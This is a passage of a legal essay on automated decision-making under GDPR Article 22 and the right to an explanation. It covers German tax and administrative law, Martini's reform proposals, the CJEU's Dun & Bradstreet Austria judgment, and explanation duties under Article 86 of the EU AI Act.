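The criticism is sound, but § 35a may be the wrong provision to criticise. It does not itself authorise any automated decision, and Article 22 requires the safeguards to be in the law that does. For a vehicle registration or a broadcasting fee, they must therefore be in the specific statute and the procedural rules that apply with it. If these together guarantee human review, § 35a does not need to provide it as well, but if they only permit automation, the exception does not apply. Access to a court is a poor substitute, because human intervention under Article 22 is supposed to come from the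 controller.

Tax and social law do not require the separate provision and directly allow authorities to issue fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Lewandowski considers these rules very far-reaching, partly because they are not limited to decisions without discretion. Taxpayers can involve an official through a field in the tax return for information they think a person should examine, but this only helps those who expect a problem. A taxpayer whose return looks simple will discover any mistake by the software only when she receives the assessment.

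### Whether the exceptions go too far

Article 22 has only three exceptions, so Martini's complaint that they are numerous is hard to accept if taken literally. The summary of the 2020 study even describes the article as setting tight limits on fully automated procedures. That description fits the consent exception where an authority is involved, and the contract exception if "necessary" has a strict meaning.

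The statutory exception supports Martini better, because it isn't limited to any subject. With suitable safeguards, a legislature can use it for car registrations, university places or tax assessments, and Ludwigs and Velling regard automated tax assessments as outstandingly important in practice. But a broad exception doesn't have to leave people poorly protected. If an official will correct a tax assessment on request, the taxpayer is better off than a borrower whose lender relies on a narrow exception and ignores her objections.

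The ban also has an effect where lawmakers do nothing. When Ludwigs and Velling wrote in 2023, Bremen and Thuringia had no counterpart to § 35a in their general procedural law. Some lawyers thought authorities could issue fully automated decisions without one, but Ludwigs and Velling concluded that Article 22 probably made such decisions unlawful there until a law permitted them.

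## The right to an explanation and the gaps for regulating AI

A borrower who wants to contest a loan refusal has to know that software made the decision, and she needs some idea why. Article 22 does not require anyone to tell her these things. Articles 13 to 15 do, but Martini reads them as applying only to decisions covered by Article 22's ban.

### Notice and the "logic involved"

Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to notice of automated decision-making and to information about its logic, all refer to Article 22. From this cross-reference Martini concludes that they apply only to full automation. If a loan officer really examines the file, the applicant therefore has no right under these provisions to learn how the software arrived at the score on the officer's screen. (Since the SCHUFA judgment she may have one against a credit agency, if the lender draws strongly on its score.)

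The controller must provide information about the logic "at least in those cases", a phrase Martini finds puzzling. It might limit the duty to decisions that rely on profiling, a reading he bases on Recital 63, or it might cover every solely automated decision. He thinks the wording allows both readings. The choice matters if a university uses software to admit everyone above a grade cut-off, since comparing two numbers hardly evaluates an applicant's personality, as profiling would. On the narrower reading, a rejected applicant learns that software made the decision but has no right to know the logic behind it.

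The wider reading is more convincing. "Those cases" comes directly after the reference to Article 22, which covers automated decisions in general and names profiling only as one form of processing. Recital 63 also supports the narrower reading less than it seems to. In the English version, only information on the consequences is limited to profiling, and people should be able to learn the logic of any automatic processing. The German version puts the limit at the end of the sentence, where it can apply to both the logic and the consequences.

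The words "at least" might extend the duty beyond Article 22. Martini saw this possibility in 2017 but noted that the GDPR does not specify the further uses. He did not derive a duty from the phrase. That seems right, because a company that risks a fine has to be able to tell what it must disclose.

### Reasons for an individual decision

In the vzbv opinion, Martini concluded that the GDPR contains no duty to give people reasons for an individual decision after it is made. A bank might tell all its applicants that income, existing debts and length of employment count towards a loan, but an applicant it turns down needs reasons for her own case to know which of these led to the rejection.

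Martini rejects three possible sources for a duty to explain decisions. It does not follow from the safeguards in Article 22(3), and he does not find it clearly enough in the information duties of Articles 12 to 15. Recital 71 mentions an explanation "of the decision reached after such assessment", but only the articles can create duties. He also reads "such assessment" as referring back to the person's right to state her point of view. On that reading, the recital would provide for an explanation only to someone who has already raised objections, and the explanation would cover whether and how the controller took them into account.

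The wording does not favour this argument. For "assessment", the German text uses *Bewertung*, the same word it uses earlier in the recital for the evaluation of personal aspects, which the software does. The drafting history supports Martini's argument better. In the European Parliament's 2014 draft, the phrase came directly after a right to a human assessment, so it originally meant an explanation of what the human had decided.

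Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had reached the same result in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They relied on the same history, in which Parliament wanted the explanation in the binding text but it ended up in a recital. They also pointed out that a controller must give the information under Articles 13 and 14 before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it requires no more.

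Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful if it means something to the data subject, who usually has no technical training, and helps her use her rights. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision. Someone who knows how a model treats its inputs, and knows her own data, can often work out why she got her result.

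That last point holds for a simple points table but is doubtful for a model with thousands of variables. The argument from purpose is still strong, because the GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, and a person who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can do little more than say she disagrees.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU took up the question in a case about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

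An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to the city's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. His list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data led to the same value. He also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

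In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so a general description of its method is not enough. The court reasoned from purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot properly use their right to state their view and contest a decision unless they first understand the reasons for it. It based the duty to explain on Article 15 and used Recital 71, which Martini had set aside, as support.

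However, the court did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty, because an ordinary person cannot follow them. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could tell a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

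This kind of explanation also eases a technical problem that Martini had raised in 2017. He wrote that even the developers of a neural network can often say only that it has reached a decision, not on what grounds. A controller can change one entry and run the software again without understanding how it works. But several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the controller chooses which one to mention. It could give a true explanation based on the applicant's age, which she can't change.

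Martini was therefore wrong about whether the right exists, at least for solely automated decisions, but nearly right about what it should contain. He argued in 2017 that people need to know the basic structure of the decision so that they can understand the guiding principles in their own case, but that a general duty to publish the program code would go too far. Martini and colleagues repeated in 2020 that Article 22 gives students no right to inspect the code of advisory software, citing marginal number 36 of the commentary. The code of a neural network would not help students much anyway, since it does not show the decision patterns the system has learned.

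In practice, the two positions differ on trade secrets. Martini holds that a duty to give reasons ends where it would expose a company's secrets to the public or reveal data about other people, such as those in a comparison group. He makes an exception where an authority can examine the material in confidence. The CJEU made such confidential review the normal procedure. A controller that invokes a trade secret must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally exclude access was incompatible with this. Trade secrecy is thus no longer a fixed limit on the right, but using the right can take a long time. More than five years passed between CK's first victory in court and the CJEU's judgment.

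### Software that only advises

The judgment does not help people when a human makes the decision with the software's support. Martini and colleagues call this area very important in practice and want the EU to close the gap soon. Their account of student-advice software shows how much personal data such programs can use. Arizona State University's eAdvisor recommends courses based on a student's own record and the experience of earlier students. Programs of this kind also use campus police, residence hall and financial records, and some record when a student logs into the university's wireless network. Their suppliers advertise that they can forecast academic success with a probability of up to 90 percent.

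A student can ask about the logic of such a program if it automatically bars her from courses. If an adviser bars her after seeing the program's forecast, she loses the special right to notice and to an explanation, even though the forecast may have been just as decisive.

The GDPR's general rules still apply to such software. A university may not simply reuse data it collected for another purpose. In their part of the study, Martini and Botta conclude that a German university could not take a student's data from her hall of residence or the student-grant office without her consent or a specific legal basis. It would also have to anonymise the data of former students, and total surveillance would violate human dignity. These rules restrict what data goes into the program, but they do much less to regulate how it weighs the data or to prevent an adviser from trusting it too readily.

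In the vzbv opinion, Martini considers extending Article 22 to decisions that rest "predominantly" on automated processing, but decides against it. He finds the idea tempting from a consumer's point of view, but thinks the ban is already too black and white and that a general ban on profiling would go too far. He is probably right, also because the change would only replace the legal dispute over "solely" with one over "predominantly".

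Martini would instead extend the information duties. Articles 13 and 14 would require companies to disclose their use of any software that is sensitive for fundamental rights and to explain its logic and effects. His examples are lending based on a score and a social network that sorts its users into personality types. Companies would have to use simple symbols, because he expects people to skip another paragraph in a privacy notice. He accepts that the duty would cost money. He also accepts that "sensitive for fundamental rights" needs a precise definition, and suggests lists of covered and exempt uses. Germany could not introduce the duty alone, because Article 23 GDPR lets member states restrict these information rights but not expand them.

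### Proposals on reasons, risk and discrimination

Martini also wants a duty to give reasons, both for solely automated decisions and for those where software assists a human. His 2017 article describes a "digital package leaflet", like the leaflet in a box of medicine, that would explain in simple terms which comparison groups, parameters and principles led to the result. The greater the danger of discrimination or harm to the person, the more detailed it would have to be. He admits this will be hard for complex learning systems, but thinks a legislature may demand something technically difficult.

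Martini raises a private law objection to his own proposal. A company does not normally have to justify refusing a contract, and even German equal treatment law does not strictly require it to. He thinks software can be treated differently because it makes unfamiliar errors and relies on correlations instead of causes, and he limits the duty to sensitive decisions where these risks arise. But a loan officer who distrusts everyone from a certain street also relies on a correlation. Scale may be the better argument, since a faulty model can reject similar applicants at every branch, not just those one prejudiced officer handles.

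Martini does not endorse a right to reasonable inferences, which Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed. Suppose a shopping site infers from a customer's slow mouse movements that she is dissatisfied, when she is just tired or has an old computer. Under their proposal, she could dispute the inference, and the company would have to explain why its method is reliable. Martini objects that nobody has a right to make others see them in a particular way. He would rather have an authority check whether the model's assumptions are valid. That makes sense for the model as a whole, but it leaves the customer without a remedy, because an inference that is sound on average can still be wrong about her.

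Martini objects that the GDPR requires companies to assess high-risk data processing in advance but not to manage the risks continuously or publish the assessment. He thinks operators of sensitive systems should do both, and that the assessments should go in a public register. Larger firms should also name a person responsible for finding errors, much like an insurer's actuary. He would exempt small companies and low-risk software from much of this and let firms withhold legitimate secrets.

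Martini also argues that the assessment under Article 35 GDPR need only examine the protection of personal data and not, for example, dangers to property or physical safety. This is too narrow, because paragraph 7 expressly requires assessing the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which would include discrimination. His demand for publication does not depend on this argument.

Discrimination is a separate problem because even correct, lawfully processed data can produce an unfair result. In one of Martini's examples, a learning system finds that the number of hours worked predicts an excellent performance rating, which puts women at a disadvantage because they work part-time more often. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) covers areas including employment, education, social benefits and everyday mass transactions, but leaves out many specialised uses of software. In 2017 Martini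 suggested extending it to all unequal treatment between private parties that results from algorithmic evaluation. By 2019 he was more cautious, because people had abused the act to collect compensation, and he suggested as an alternative adding only particular areas, such as consumer contracts based on scoring.

A wider act would help little if victims could not prove their case. A public campaign called OpenSCHUFA collected people's credit reports to test the agency's scoring from outside, but it soon reached its limits because it had too little data and the data were too uniform. Martini therefore wants supervisory authorities to have direct technical access to the system a company is actually using. Consumer associations could force an authority to run a test if they had evidence of unlawful practice, but would not get access themselves, because deep tests might expose trade secrets or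 disrupt the system. For less sensitive uses, companies could decide how much to log, but would bear the burden of proof in court if their records were too thin.

### What the AI Act adds

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by use. They include software for university admissions, recruitment and credit checks. Martini co-edits a commentary on the Act with the Viennese law professor Christiane Wendehorst. His reform proposals predate the Act, so readers can use them to assess it, but they do not include his own assessment of it.

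Article 86 directly addresses his complaint about decision support. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, except systems for critical infrastructure. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not contain the word "solely", so a borrower whose loan officer read the file, considered the score and refused can ask for an explanation, which she could not do under Martini's reading of the GDPR.

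Disputes may still arise over the human's part in a decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the duty to explain under Article 86 of the AI Act, treat it as a separate condition that the decision be based on the system's output. A loan officer might see a poor score but refuse the loan because the applicant has lost her job. The bank could argue that the score played no part, and she would find that hard to disprove. The duty falls on the bank as the system's user, and if the bank bought the software, it can pass on only what the supplier has told it.

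For eAdvisor, the Act probably closes much of the gap. Annex III covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, including when a university uses the results to steer a student's learning. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human assessment, but never those that profile people. A student could therefore probably demand an explanation if an adviser barred her from courses on the program's advice, but she could not demand one for a mere unwelcome course recommendation, because its effect on her is too small.

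Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, says Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. This date follows the Act's original timetable, which also covered the duties for Annex III systems. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing those duties until December 2027 at the latest as part of the Digital Omnibus, so the 2026 date may not hold for them. A postponement would probably also weaken Article 86 in the meantime, since the right applies only where a system counts as high-risk.

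Several of the other duties resemble Martini's proposals. Users of listed systems must tell people that the software makes or supports decisions about them, though the Act does not require the symbols he proposed. Suppliers must manage risks throughout a system's life, build in automatic logging and examine training data for bias. Public bodies, and private lenders that use such systems for credit checks, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and report the results to the market surveillance authority. Martini wanted such assessments to be published, but only public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, so a bank does not have to publish its assessment.

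Protection against discrimination remains the weakest part. Stanciu describes Article 86 as the only right the Act gives to affected people. Someone who learns from an explanation that the software put her at a disadvantage must seek compensation under other law, which in Germany still means the AGG, with its limited list of areas. Most of the duties do not apply to software outside Annex III. The social network that sorts its users into personality types will usually fall outside the Annex, unless it does so for one of the listed purposes.
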